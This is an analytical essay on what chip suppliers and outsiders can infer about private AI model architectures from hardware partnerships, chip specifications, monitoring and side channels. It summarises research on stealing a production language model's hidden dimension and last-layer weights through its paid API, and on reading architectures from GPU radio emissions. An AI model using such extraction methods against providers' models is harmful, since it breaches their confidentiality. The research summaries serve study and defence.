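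The workload also shows how a laboratory divides its computing between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and the chips mostly do arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model grades them, and the laboratory adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The model writes these answers through decode, which is limited by memory, so a training job that spends half its time on decode is very likely doing a lot of reinforcement learning.

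Google now builds separate chips along roughly these lines. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) explains that the needs of pre-training, post-training and serving have diverged. Post-training covers everything done to a model after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. Google designed TPU 8t mainly for pre-training and TPU 8i for post-training and serving. A customer's mix of chip orders would give Google only a rough idea of the customer's reinforcement learning, because the customer would also use TPU 8i to serve its users. A description of the training job would reveal much more, but it would not include the tasks or the graders. Many graders run on ordinary processors, which the accelerator's designers have no reason to look at.

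### Recovering an architecture without being told

Researchers have recovered parts of architectures with much less access than a chip partner has. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used only the paid interface that OpenAI offered to developers. A language model's last layer expands a hidden list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the length of the hidden list can be inferred from the scores.

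With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested five of its models and recovered the exact hidden dimension of each, which OpenAI confirmed. It was 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. At OpenAI's request, they didn't publish the figure for the two versions of GPT-3.5. For ada and babbage, they also recovered all the weights of the last layer, up to a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the outputs alone, for less than $20 in total. They saw no obvious way to recover anything beyond that layer.

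The method had limits even then. On the open model GPT-2 Small, it gave a hidden dimension of about 757 instead of the real 768, because the model effectively uses only 757. Carlini and colleagues also showed that a developer could disguise the number, making GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024. A later paper, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), finds that with some kinds of final layer, the measured size is larger than the amount of information the model carries there. After hearing about the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive, so its past results are little evidence of what a customer could learn from today's interfaces.

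Still, a single leaked number can be more useful to someone who already has others. Knowing the hidden dimension would have distinguished the two invented models with the same KV cache, because the 40-layer one has to be 1.4 times as wide to hold the same number of weights. A chip partner that knows only ratios could combine them with a number like this from another source.

Hardware can also reveal the architecture of the model it runs. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded the radio signals that a GPU gives off while running a neural network, and trained another network to infer the architecture from them. They tested it on five consumer GPUs, using 260 architectures that were not in its training data. It identified the right layer type for 97.6% of each recording and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right, such as hidden size and number of attention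 heads, but it recovered no weights.

Results varied a good deal around those averages. The reconstructed sequence of layers needed about 14 corrections per 100 layers on average, and about 20 for ResNet-101, a deep image network. Accuracy on layer types fell to 42.3% at a distance of seven metres, and averaged 70.5% when the researchers trained the system on one generation of GPU and tested it on another. The networks were small by current standards, and the team left language models spread over several GPUs to future work. Layer types missing from the training data were also hard to identify, so the method would do worst on a new design.

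Xiao and colleagues then rebuilt four image networks from the signals and trained the copies, which came within about one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. But the researchers gave the copies the same training data, optimiser and number of passes through the data as the originals. A rival with only the architecture would have to find all of that itself.

Weights are much harder to get this way. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extracted them from a two-layer image network on a small GPU for embedded devices, with a probe almost touching the chip. For language models, they did only an exploratory analysis, though they could detect the GPU's signals from a metre away through glass. A frontier model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, spread over many chips that work in parallel and mask one another's signals.

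A company that owns the chips could in principle record the power use, memory traffic and network traffic of its machines while a customer's model runs on them. Mohammadi and colleagues describe studies in which memory access patterns on a custom accelerator exposed the architecture and weights of an encrypted image network, and in which a program recovered the layer sizes of a network running on the same GPU. Most of the 30 to 40 studies they cover concern small networks, and they list transformers among the subjects for future research. These studies aren't evidence that a cloud company has used such methods on a customer, but they suggest that a laboratory reveals part of its architecture when it runs a model on a partner's machines, even if it never shares a kernel.

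### Reading a finished chip

Outsiders can also work backwards from a chip's published specifications to a model's architecture. They are in the weakest position, because they see neither the workload nor the machine running it. Google's eighth-generation TPUs, announced in April 2026, and Amazon's Trainium3 are good test cases.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM per chip | 216 GB | 288 GB | 144 GB |
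| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s | about 4,900 GB/s |
| Peak four-bit operations per second | 12,600 trillion | 10,100 trillion | about 2,500 trillion |
| Most chips in one scale-up group | 9,600 | 1,152 | 144 |

The TPU figures come from Gupta and Mugazambi. The Trainium3 bandwidth follows from the memory speed that Patel and colleagues give. Its arithmetic rate follows from the 362,500 trillion operations a second that Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* lists for 144 chips.

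A chip's memory size is weak evidence of model size, because designers choose from a short list of sizes that the memory makers offer. Trainium3 has four stacks of HBM with 36 gigabytes each. Google and OpenAI seem to have bought stacks of the same size, since Google's chips have 216 and 288 gigabytes, six and eight times 36, and OpenAI's Jalapeño also has 216. The ratio of capacity to speed is hardly more informative. TPU 8t can read its whole memory in 33 milliseconds and TPU 8i in just over 33, although Google built the first for training and the second for serving.

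On-chip memory looks more promising, because designers can choose almost any amount, and Google has explained its choice. TPU 8i has 384 megabytes, three times as much as the previous generation. According to Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google sized it for the KV cache of reasoning models "at production scale". Vahdat is Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, so this is about as direct a link between a specification and a family of private models as a company is likely to publish. Even so, the number doesn't give the size of the cache:

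384 megabytes ÷ 70,272 bytes ≈ 5,500 tokens, with DeepSeek-V3's cache

384 megabytes ÷ 890 bytes ≈ 430,000 tokens, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache

Either could be a sensible design, depending on how many chips share a conversation and how many conversations each chip handles, and Google gives neither figure. An outsider learns that Google expected the KV cache of its reasoning models to be worth keeping on the chip, but can't tell whether those models store their caches more like the first DeepSeek model or the second.

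Outsiders can infer a little about the kind of model from the network. Data crossing a group of 1,024 chips may need 16 hops between chips in the 3D torus that Google uses for TPU 8t, but at most seven in TPU 8i's new layout. Gupta and Mugazambi say this helps mixture-of-experts and reasoning models, so Google expects to serve large mixtures of experts. This is unsurprising, since DeepSeek and others have published models of that kind. The total memory doesn't show how large Google's models are. The 1,024 active chips in a full group have 295 terabytes of HBM, enough for 590 trillion four-bit weights, over 300 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has. Google presumably uses that memory for many users' conversations and for several copies of a model, or several models.

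A chip's number formats also hint at the direction of model design. Trainium3 runs four-bit arithmetic no faster than eight-bit. According to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*, Amazon has promised that Trainium4 will have at least six times Trainium3's four-bit speed and three times its eight-bit speed, so the new chip should run four-bit numbers about twice as fast as eight-bit ones. Amazon evidently expects important customers to want four-bit arithmetic, but these figures don't show which customers, or whether they want it for training or serving. Amazon could also be responding to competition, because by Tom's Hardware's figures Nvidia's GB300 racks already run four-bit numbers three times as fast as eight-bit ones.

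Patel and colleagues go further with Trainium3. They note that Amazon doubled its eight-bit speed over Trainium2 but left BF16 speed unchanged, and say that very skilled users such as Anthropic can train in eight bits and won't need BF16. The specification fits that claim, but it would fit equally well if Amazon had room on the chip for only one improvement. SemiAnalysis also has industry sources, and the article doesn't separate what the analysts inferred from the chip from what sources told them, so readers can't use the analysts' accuracy to judge how much a specification alone reveals.

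The analysts' account of Trainium3's racks shows how inferring model size from hardware can go wrong. They say that groups of 64 chips are more than enough for mixture-of-experts models with 2 to 3 trillion weights, and that groups of 144 help noticeably above 4 trillion. They expect most of the Trainium3 chips deployed in 2026 to go into groups of 64, but they attribute this to cooling. The smaller system is air-cooled, so Amazon can install it in data centres that aren't ready for liquid cooling. The expected deployment therefore doesn't imply that Amazon's customers run models of under 4 trillion weights.

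There doesn't seem to be a published test of how accurate readings of this kind are, comparing predictions from a chip's specification with a laboratory's real models. One reason to expect poor results is that the specifications reflect old forecasts as well as current models. Vahdat writes that Google anticipated the growing demand for inference several years before these TPUs came out. Google also sells time on the chips to outside customers, including the trading firm Citadel Securities, and both chips can run many kinds of workload. An outsider who studied TPU v2 in 2017 for hints about Google's next models would not have predicted the transformer.

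## What do Amazon and Google learn from Anthropic?

Amazon's chip designers can ask Anthropic about its models, while outsiders have to guess at private models from chip specifications. Anthropic's head of computing has said publicly that his staff discuss future chips with Amazon, so Amazon almost certainly learns something about what planned Claude models will need. How much they discuss the architecture isn't public. Anthropic also uses a very large number of Google's TPUs, but its public statements about them are mostly about capacity. Amazon and Google might also learn about Claude by running machines on which Anthropic trains and serves it.

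### How the work on Trainium began

Anthropic has been a customer of Amazon's cloud, AWS, since 2021, according to Amazon. *Inside Amazon's stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune report, dates Anthropic's work with Annapurna Labs to 2022. Annapurna's Gadi Hutt told Goldman that his team usually asks customers what they plan to build so that it can guide them. Anthropic's training-performance team declined to explain, saying "No, just give it to us," and came back with a full report of the tests they had run over a weekend.

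Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, told Goldman that he got access to Trainium on a Friday and tried to build a few small neural networks on it, but some basic functions didn't work. He said he sent Annapurna a list of the problems, and its engineers improved the system in rounds while Anthropic kept testing. Hutt told the news site Semafor, which toured Annapurna's Austin laboratory in 2025, that an Anthropic employee found a flaw before the weekend was over. The flaw was in the compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions for the chip, and it was slowing Trainium down.

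Brown and Hutt had an interest in making the partnership sound good and spoke roughly three years later, but their accounts are consistent. Amazon learned about faults in its own software and probably very little about Claude, since small test networks are enough to expose a broken compiler. Amazon would have learned much more from an answer to Annapurna's usual question.

In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and it has since put in about $18 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Amazon said in 2023 that Anthropic would train and run its future models on Trainium and Inferentia, Amazon's inference chip, and "will collaborate with us in the development of future Trainium and Inferentia technology". Anthropic may not have offered this help in return for the investment. Hutt says the collaboration started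 first, and two people familiar with the matter told Semafor that Anthropic's agreement to use the chips was separate from Amazon's decision to invest.

### Advice on future chips

By 2025, Brown told Goldman, the two companies were communicating frequently on everything from low-level optimisation to "high-level architectural decisions for next-generation chips". He said the hardware had to suit models that were still years away as well as current ones. Nafea Bshara, a co-founder of Annapurna, said Amazon wants this collaboration because a new chip takes 18 to 36 months to deliver, so his team needs to work with the companies pushing the technology forward. He considered Anthropic by far the best of them.

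Brown's statement is the clearest public evidence that knowledge about planned Claude models reaches Amazon's chip designers. Anthropic would find it hard to discuss a chip for models two or three years away without saying whether they will need, for example, more memory or faster links. A chip team needs these overall ratios first. Brown gave no examples, so his statement doesn't show whether Anthropic also shares the sizes of particular operations or describes new kinds of layer.

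Bshara said Annapurna also gets valuable feedback from Amazon's own artificial general intelligence team and from open-source developers, so outsiders can't easily tell which features of Trainium came from Anthropic. The same chip designers therefore hear from both Anthropic and colleagues who build competing models.

Anthropic and Amazon expanded their agreement in April 2026. In Anthropic's announcement, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said Anthropic's commitment to run its models on Trainium for the next decade "reflects the progress we've made together on custom silicon". According to an investors' article on Webull, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Even if each chip took 36 months, Amazon could design three more generations one after another in that time. Anthropic will have to run its models on those chips, so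 it has a strong reason to keep telling Amazon what the models need.

### Who writes the code for Claude

Kernels reveal a lot about a model's architecture, and Anthropic appears to write its own for Trainium. Amazon has made writing them easier by giving Anthropic information that chip companies often hide.

Brown told Semafor that Anthropic employs engineers who can reverse-engineer Nvidia's GPUs to find their instruction set, the list of basic commands a chip can execute. Nvidia obscures it to hide it from competitors. Amazon agreed to open Trainium's instruction set, which Brown called a key benefit of moving to Trainium2.

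An engineer who has the instruction set can write a kernel, find out why it is slow and rewrite it without involving the chip maker. Otherwise, the engineer has to work out the instructions, as Anthropic did for Nvidia's chips, or show the slow kernel to the vendor and ask for help. Anthropic therefore has to tell Amazon less about Claude when Amazon shares more about the chip.

Semafor points out that Anthropic and a few other skilled firms can also use this access to help improve the chip, which means telling Amazon something about what they need. For example, if Anthropic asked for a faster way to find the largest entries in a long list, Amazon might guess that it was working on selective attention like DeepSeek's. Such a request reveals far less than a kernel does, but it could reach Amazon years before the model comes out.

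Patel and colleagues say that Anthropic runs a custom inference engine on Trainium and writes all its own kernels in NKI, Amazon's kernel language. An inference engine is the program that groups users' requests into batches and decides which chips handle them. For the open models that Amazon serves itself, such as DeepSeek's and Qwen, it uses its own version of vLLM, an open-source engine. The analysts don't name a source for this, but it fits what Brown told Semafor about his engineers. If they are right, Amazon can supply Anthropic with chips without handling the code that contains Claude's serving patterns.

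Patel and colleagues also describe a choice in the Trainium3 software that suited Anthropic. The chip has several cores, and a setting determines how many a program treats as one. At launch Amazon supported only settings of one or two, which the expert kernel engineers at Amazon and Anthropic prefer. Most other researchers prefer to program eight cores as one, and Amazon did not plan to support that until mid-2026. This is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, because Amazon's own experts wanted the same thing.

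Amazon also planned to publish the source code of the NKI compiler. Anthropic's engineers could then track down a compiler bug themselves and send Amazon the fix without sharing the kernel that exposed it.

Goldman reports that Anthropic had optimised its Claude models for Trainium2 by December 2024, when the company said that Claude Haiku 3.5 ran 60% faster than its baseline. Anthropic described the tuning as its own work. Commercial Claude models were therefore running on Amazon's chips less than three years after the first weekend of tests.

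### Who else sees Trainium's requirements

Anthropic's advice to Amazon can reach other companies, because Amazon doesn't do all the design work itself. According to Patel and colleagues, Annapurna designs the circuits of Trainium3, and a Taiwanese company, Alchip, turns them into a physical layout and designs the package. Marvell did the design work on Trainium2 and proposed a version of Trainium3 that put the chip's external connections on a separate piece of silicon, but Amazon chose Alchip instead.

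Marvell would have needed targets for arithmetic, memory and links to design its version. If the analysts are right, Marvell knows roughly what Amazon wanted from Trainium3 even though it didn't get the job, and that includes anything Amazon wanted because of Anthropic. But Marvell would have seen the targets without the reasons for them, and many different models would fit those targets.

Patel and colleagues expect Amazon to build two versions of Trainium4, one of which will use Nvidia's NVLink to connect the chips. Nvidia would then have to help fit NVLink into the design, and would learn how fast the links have to be and perhaps how many chips Amazon wants in a group. Amazon says it builds for many customers, so Nvidia would find it hard to tell which requirements came from Anthropic.

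### Project Rainier

Anthropic had trained earlier Claude models on Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and Semafor reported that it had agreed to train the next one on Project Rainier, Amazon's Trainium supercomputer. Amazon and Anthropic said the system would use hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips and provide more than five times the computing power used to train the leading models of the time. In October 2025, Anthropic still described it as hundreds of thousands of chips, spread over several US data centres. The figure in Webull's 2026 article is over a million, which would be plausible growth for a year, but the article is a weaker source than the companies' own statements.

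Anthropic can use all of Rainier for one training job, even though the chips are in several buildings. Hutt told Semafor that the buildings would act as one computer. How fast the links between them need to be depends on how often the chips exchange results and how much they send each time, both of which are part of the training recipe. Amazon's network engineers would need at least a rough figure for the traffic. Hutt didn't say whether Anthropic supplied one, and Amazon could instead have built the fastest links it could afford and let Anthropic adapt to them.

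Goldman reports that Amazon's Annapurna also continuously monitors Trainium chips in AWS data centres. It sets their voltages and frequencies, tracks the health of each chip, board and system, and looks for signs of failure. Rami Sinno, Annapurna's engineering director, said that if the monitoring system detects a risk, it shuts the chip down and starts another.

Researchers have inferred the layers of small networks from the radio signals of a single GPU, but a health monitor doesn't need to sample nearly that finely. Even cruder records, such as the number of chips in a job and its duration, would give Amazon a good estimate of how much computation went into a new model. If the chips spent much of their time waiting for memory, that would hint that reinforcement learning made up a large share of the work. Sinno described the monitoring only as protection against failures, and there is no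 public evidence that Amazon uses it to study customers' models.

Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on work that customers don't see. It filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale, on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year and estimates that less than a third of this went on serving Claude's customers. Most of the rest paid for research and development, which includes training models that Anthropic hasn't released. The reported figures don't divide the spending by chip type, so it isn't clear how much of this research runs on Amazon's machines.

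### How much detail reaches Amazon

There is good evidence that Amazon learns the overall ratios, since Brown says his team discusses the architecture of future chips with Annapurna. Amazon probably also learns the sizes of some operations, because Brown mentions low-level optimisation, and engineers can hardly discuss why a matrix multiplication is slow without mentioning the size of the matrices. But they could use an invented example of similar size, and neither company has described what these conversations contain.

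There is less evidence that Amazon sees Anthropic's kernels. Anthropic's engineers write them and have the instruction set, so they would need to show Amazon only the parts they can't fix themselves. Amazon might have seen a few complete kernels or none.

Amazon's data centres hold Claude's weights, because Anthropic trains Claude there and Amazon sells access to it through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. Annapurna's engineers may not have access to those weights, since a cloud company can separate the staff who run its machines from the staff who design them and restrict what both groups see. The companies' public statements about Trainium don't cover those restrictions, so we can't tell from them whether a chip designer could get access to the weights.

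### What Anthropic gets from Google

Anthropic was training Claude on TPUs before it moved to Rainier, so Google has hosted its most sensitive work for years. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a large increase in its TPU use. The capefearadvisors investment newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts the increase at up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of power. In April 2026, Anthropic made another agreement, with Google and Broadcom, which the investment site inter.capital puts at about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs between 2027 and 2031.

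According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Google therefore knows years ahead roughly how much computing Anthropic plans to use. From this it can learn about Anthropic's ambitions, but hardly anything about the architecture of its models.

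To make a model run well on TPUs, a laboratory has to adjust it to the chips in several ways, and it can do most of this alone. One is to fit the model's matrices to the chip's grid of multipliers. On a grid 128 columns wide, like the one in TPU v2, a matrix with 1,300 columns takes eleven passes, and the last pass uses only 20 of the 128 columns:

1,300 ÷ (11 × 128) ≈ 92% of the grid in use

With 1,280 columns, the matrix would take ten full passes with no waste. An engineer who knows the grid's size can calculate this without telling Google the matrix's size.

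The laboratory also has to spread the model across many chips. Data for a distant Ironwood chip passes through the chips in between, so engineers put the parts of the model that exchange the most data on neighbouring chips. They also have to choose number formats, which they can test on the real weights without showing the weights to Google's chip designers.

Compiler faults are harder to deal with privately. The customer can usually work around a fault, but for Google to fix it, someone has to send a program that triggers it, which could be a whole kernel or a few lines of code. Anthropic's first tests of Trainium show that small made-up networks can be enough. A fault that appears only at large sizes or in an unusual operation might force a laboratory to reveal more.

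Mint reports that Anthropic manages its Trainium chips, TPUs and GPUs "as a single, fungible pool", with software that sends each workload to the chips where it is most productive. Anthropic also said when announcing the 2026 agreement that it matches workloads to the best-suited chips. So Anthropic's engineers must know TPUs very well, and they presumably ask Google for less help than a typical customer would. Brown told Semafor in 2025 that supporting more than one kind of chip has a huge upfront cost. One benefit to Anthropic is that no single supplier sees all its work.

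Amazon's statement describes Anthropic as advising on the design of future Trainium chips, but neither of the two TPU announcements describes it as doing the same for TPUs. Google also has less reason to ask for advice, because its chip architects get their forecasts from its own modelling researchers, according to Jeff Dean. Still, Anthropic is one of the largest TPU customers, and it would be unusual for Google never to ask it what to improve.

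Google certainly learns the size and timing of Anthropic's orders, and it may learn the sizes of some operations when something goes wrong. There is little public evidence that it gets complete kernels or a forecast of future models. Like Amazon, Google sells access to Claude, so its cloud runs finished models with their weights. This doesn't show that either company's chip designers or modelling researchers can see the weights.

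### OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs

OpenAI may soon be in a similar position. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported the plan in October 2026, citing one unnamed person, but couldn't learn the financial terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* followed on 28 October, also citing one unnamed person, possibly the same one, who said the terms weren't final. OpenAI and Google declined to comment.

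OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025 to support its products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips*. How much Google would learn from a purchase depends partly on where the chips go. If OpenAI put them in its own data centres, Google wouldn't be running the machines. If Google kept them in its cloud, it would know at least how many chips OpenAI was using and when. Oracle announced on 27 October that it would offer TPUs in its cloud too, so a customer can now use Google's chips on a third company's machines.

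OpenAI might need unusually little help from Google's engineers. Bloomberg notes that Richard Ho, OpenAI's hardware chief, used to work on TPUs. He and other former Google staff would know a good deal about how TPUs work and where they are slow, at least for the generations they worked on.

### Anthropic's account of its suppliers

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the cloud companies that sell it computing power as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times, and warns that they could favour their own models. It also says they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

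Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Anthropic's earlier confidential draft, that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". Reuters adds that the cloud companies' knowledge of Anthropic's prices could influence how they allocate computing power. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists Broadcom and TSMC, which manufactures the chips in Taiwan, among the suppliers that Anthropic depends on for infrastructure.

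All of these warnings concern prices, access and competition. The press reports quote none about suppliers learning how Claude models work, but reporters chose what seemed most newsworthy from more than 90 pages of risk factors, so the lack of one isn't reassuring. Such a warning would show only that Anthropic's lawyers thought the risk was possible, because a company preparing to sell shares has to describe risks that could matter to investors.

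Partners could conceivably also learn about Anthropic as shareholders, but this looks like a minor channel. Anthropic says on the cover pages of its prospectus that its class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them, belong mainly to strategic business partners. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon has capped its stake at 12%. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so it presumably gets revenue figures, but these don't show how the models work.

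Anthropic would find it expensive to leave either supplier because it has to pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, and ten years is a long time to depend on the Trainium team. In principle, its single pool lets it keep the most secret work with whichever supplier it trusts most. Training a new architecture is the work it would most want to keep from a competitor, but Patrick Moorhead, an analyst quoted by Mint, says that training is harder to move between chip platforms than running a finished model.

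Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centres. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, Anthropic calls the plan Anthropic Direct. Other companies will provide the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity, paying $125.2 billion over five years. If TPUs go into these buildings, neither Google nor Amazon will monitor them, and the company that does will probably have no models of its own to improve. Google would still supply the chips and probably the compiler, so it would still hear about some faults. Anthropic says it wants to depend less on suppliers that compete with it, and greater secrecy may only be a side benefit.

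## What does Broadcom learn from OpenAI and Anthropic?

Broadcom learns a great deal about OpenAI's chip and probably much less about OpenAI's models. Its engineers turn a finished design into something a factory can make, and they can do that without knowing why OpenAI wanted each feature. From Anthropic, Broadcom mostly learns how many chips the company needs and when, because the chips it is known to supply to Anthropic are Google's TPUs. Microsoft may be able to learn more about OpenAI than Broadcom does, since its agreement with OpenAI has covered both the models and the data-centre hardware.

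### From the agreement to the first chips

OpenAI and Broadcom had probably finished most of the design work by the time they announced their agreement on 13 October 2025. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from mid-2024 to tape-out, which would put tape-out at about the time of the announcement, and OpenAI mentioned "long-standing agreements" with Broadcom on developing and supplying the chips. The new details were the scale, 10 gigawatts, and a term sheet (an outline of a deal's main points, usually written before the full contract) for deploying the racks. Broadcom planned to start installing racks in the second half of 2026.

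The companies unveiled Jalapeño on 24 June 2026, and OpenAI promised a detailed technical report on the chip's performance. It published results on 25 August and presented the chip at Hot Chips, a yearly conference for chip designers. OpenAI reported that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems on three open models. Shan and colleagues watched some of the runs but caution that OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and that Jalapeño's real competitors will be Nvidia's newer Rubin chips.

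Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* counts OpenAI's claimed nine months of development from RTL, the code that describes a chip's circuits, to tape-out. Engineers write RTL after they have settled the architecture, so the project would have started earlier. OpenAI has also said that in early 2025 it started using its o3-mini model to help design Jalapeño. Both details support a project start in early 2025.

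Deployment is at an early stage. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, OpenAI expected small installations around the end of 2026 and a broader rollout in 2027. On 1 December, Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* cited a report by The Information that OpenAI was in talks to put about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre leased from SoftBank-backed SB Energy. Reuters couldn't verify the report. The 300 megawatts would be 3% of the planned 10 gigawatts and would run about 250,000 chips, based on OpenAI's figure of 1.18 kilowatts of total power per chip.

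### How closely the chip follows OpenAI's models

OpenAI says its roadmap of models, kernels, serving systems and product needs informed the chip's design. Richard Ho, OpenAI's hardware chief, credited "detailed insights from our close collaboration with OpenAI researchers", presumably referring to collaboration within OpenAI. Broadcom then implemented the design and supplied its Tomahawk switch chips for the network, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

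The boundary may be less clear than that. OpenAI also describes the chip as "co-developed", and Broadcom's Hock Tan spoke of "co-developing our industry-leading silicon directly with OpenAI". Both companies want credit for the chip, so the wording is weak evidence either way, but it leaves open the possibility that Broadcom's architects discussed OpenAI's future models with the people who designed the chip.

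Jalapeño's design should reveal a lot about OpenAI's models if the chip suits only those models, but the evidence suggests that it suits others too. Shan and colleagues call the idea that OpenAI specialised the chip for its own models simply wrong, and Ho told reporters it was "a very general purpose device", according to HotHardware. Two of the three models in the August tests came from other laboratories, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. OpenAI also says its engineers used its coding tool, Codex, to get three open models outside the original production plan running at high performance within two months.

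OpenAI claims that Jalapeño's advantage was even larger on its own frontier models, which it attributes to their size, but it has published no figures. Some tuning for OpenAI's models would produce the same result, so the claim doesn't show how specialised the chip is. However, a chip that runs DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models this well can't depend on many details specific to OpenAI.

### What an implementation partner has to receive

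Neither company has published a list of what OpenAI gave Broadcom. Implementation work in general needs the items in the left-hand column below.

| The partner needs | What it uses this for | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| The circuits, as RTL or as a list of logic gates and their connections | Laying out transistors and wires | The reasons for choosing those circuits |
| Targets for clock speed, power and link speed | Checking timing, cooling and power supply | The models behind the targets |
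| Programs or test patterns that exercise the chip | Finding the highest power draw and any manufacturing faults | The laboratory's real kernels and weights |
| Order sizes and dates | Reserving factory capacity and memory | The products that will run on the chips |

Test programs are the item most likely to reveal something about a model, because power and heat depend on what the chip is running. A generous safety margin reduces the need for realistic test programs. OpenAI rates Jalapeño at 700 watts but measured no more than 550 watts of sustained power on the workloads it tested. An engineer designing the power supply for 700 watts doesn't need to know which model draws 550. OpenAI hasn't said that secrecy was a reason for the margin, and chip companies leave margins for many other reasons.

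The chip's design still reveals some of OpenAI's plans. Tom's Hardware lists Jalapeño's peak speed as 3,400 trillion eight-bit operations a second and 13,400 trillion four-bit operations, almost four times as many. Trainium3, by contrast, is no faster in four bits than in eight. Anyone who saw Jalapeño's circuits would conclude that OpenAI meant to serve its models mostly in four bits.

The memory is also unusually fast for its size:

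216 gigabytes ÷ 15,400 gigabytes per second ≈ 14 milliseconds to read all of it

Google's TPU 8i takes about 33 milliseconds. This suggests that OpenAI cared a lot about decode, which needs fast memory, though part of the difference comes from Jalapeño's newer generation of memory, HBM4.

Broadcom could learn more about the models from the network, which connects 128 chips within a rack at 600 gigabytes a second per chip, and 2,048 chips across 16 racks at 200 gigabytes a second per chip. OpenAI gave the higher bandwidth to tensor-parallel traffic, which arises when several chips share one matrix multiplication, and the lower to expert-parallel traffic, which arises when a model's experts sit on different chips. Broadcom supplies the switches, so it would have had to know the speeds, and it could easily have inferred that OpenAI planned to spread mixtures of experts over many chips. It couldn't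 have inferred the size of the models, because one rack's memory would hold a trillion-weight model at four bits per weight more than 50 times over, and OpenAI presumably wants most of that space for users' conversations.

OpenAI presented these facts publicly at Hot Chips, so it evidently doesn't consider them very sensitive once the chip exists. Broadcom had them by tape-out, roughly nine months earlier, and probably well before that. Its advantage over an attentive outsider is therefore mostly that it learns such facts earlier, and this happens again with each generation. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that the second-generation chip was within months of tape-out. HotHardware gives 2028 as its reported arrival date. If both are right, Broadcom will know the finished design for a year or more before the chip is in use.

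Shortages may force OpenAI to disclose some of its plans even earlier. The three companies that make HBM have sold their capacity through 2027, so OpenAI or its suppliers have to reserve memory long in advance. A reservation shows how many stacks OpenAI wants and roughly when. The memory maker would also need the number of chips to work out how much memory each chip will have.

### Running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on the samples

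OpenAI has run several of its own models on Jalapeño. In June it named one, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, and in August it reported internal tests on frontier models that it did not name. Running any of these models required loading its weights and kernels into the machines, and a person with full access to those machines could in principle copy both. Engineering samples usually have debug connections that let engineers stop a chip and read out its contents, and the company that implemented the chip is likely to know how those connections work.

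What Broadcom learned therefore depends partly on who ran the tests and where. Tom's Hardware reported that the working chips were in OpenAI's labs, and Shan and colleagues ran their benchmark there with OpenAI's engineers. If OpenAI's own staff also ran Spark there, Broadcom needed to see only results such as speed, temperature and power draw. But in June, OpenAI didn't say which lab it meant.

Failed runs probably reveal more than successful ones, because when a chip gives a wrong answer, engineers tracing the fault want the exact instructions and data that led to it. OpenAI could reduce these to a short program that triggers the same fault, or try to reproduce it on an open model. OpenAI's own open model, GPT-OSS, was a good substitute and was running on Jalapeño by August.

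Even if Broadcom had obtained everything on the machines that ran Spark, it would have had only one finished model. It could have guessed that OpenAI's next models would share some of Spark's features, but it would not have had the forecast behind the second and third generations of the chip.

### One supplier for several rivals

Broadcom works with Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time. In April 2026 it signed a long-term agreement to help develop future generations of Google's TPU and supply networking parts for Google's next racks, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Broadcom therefore has advance knowledge of both Google's and OpenAI's chips. If OpenAI goes ahead with its reported purchase of TPUs, Broadcom will have helped build two of the chips OpenAI uses.

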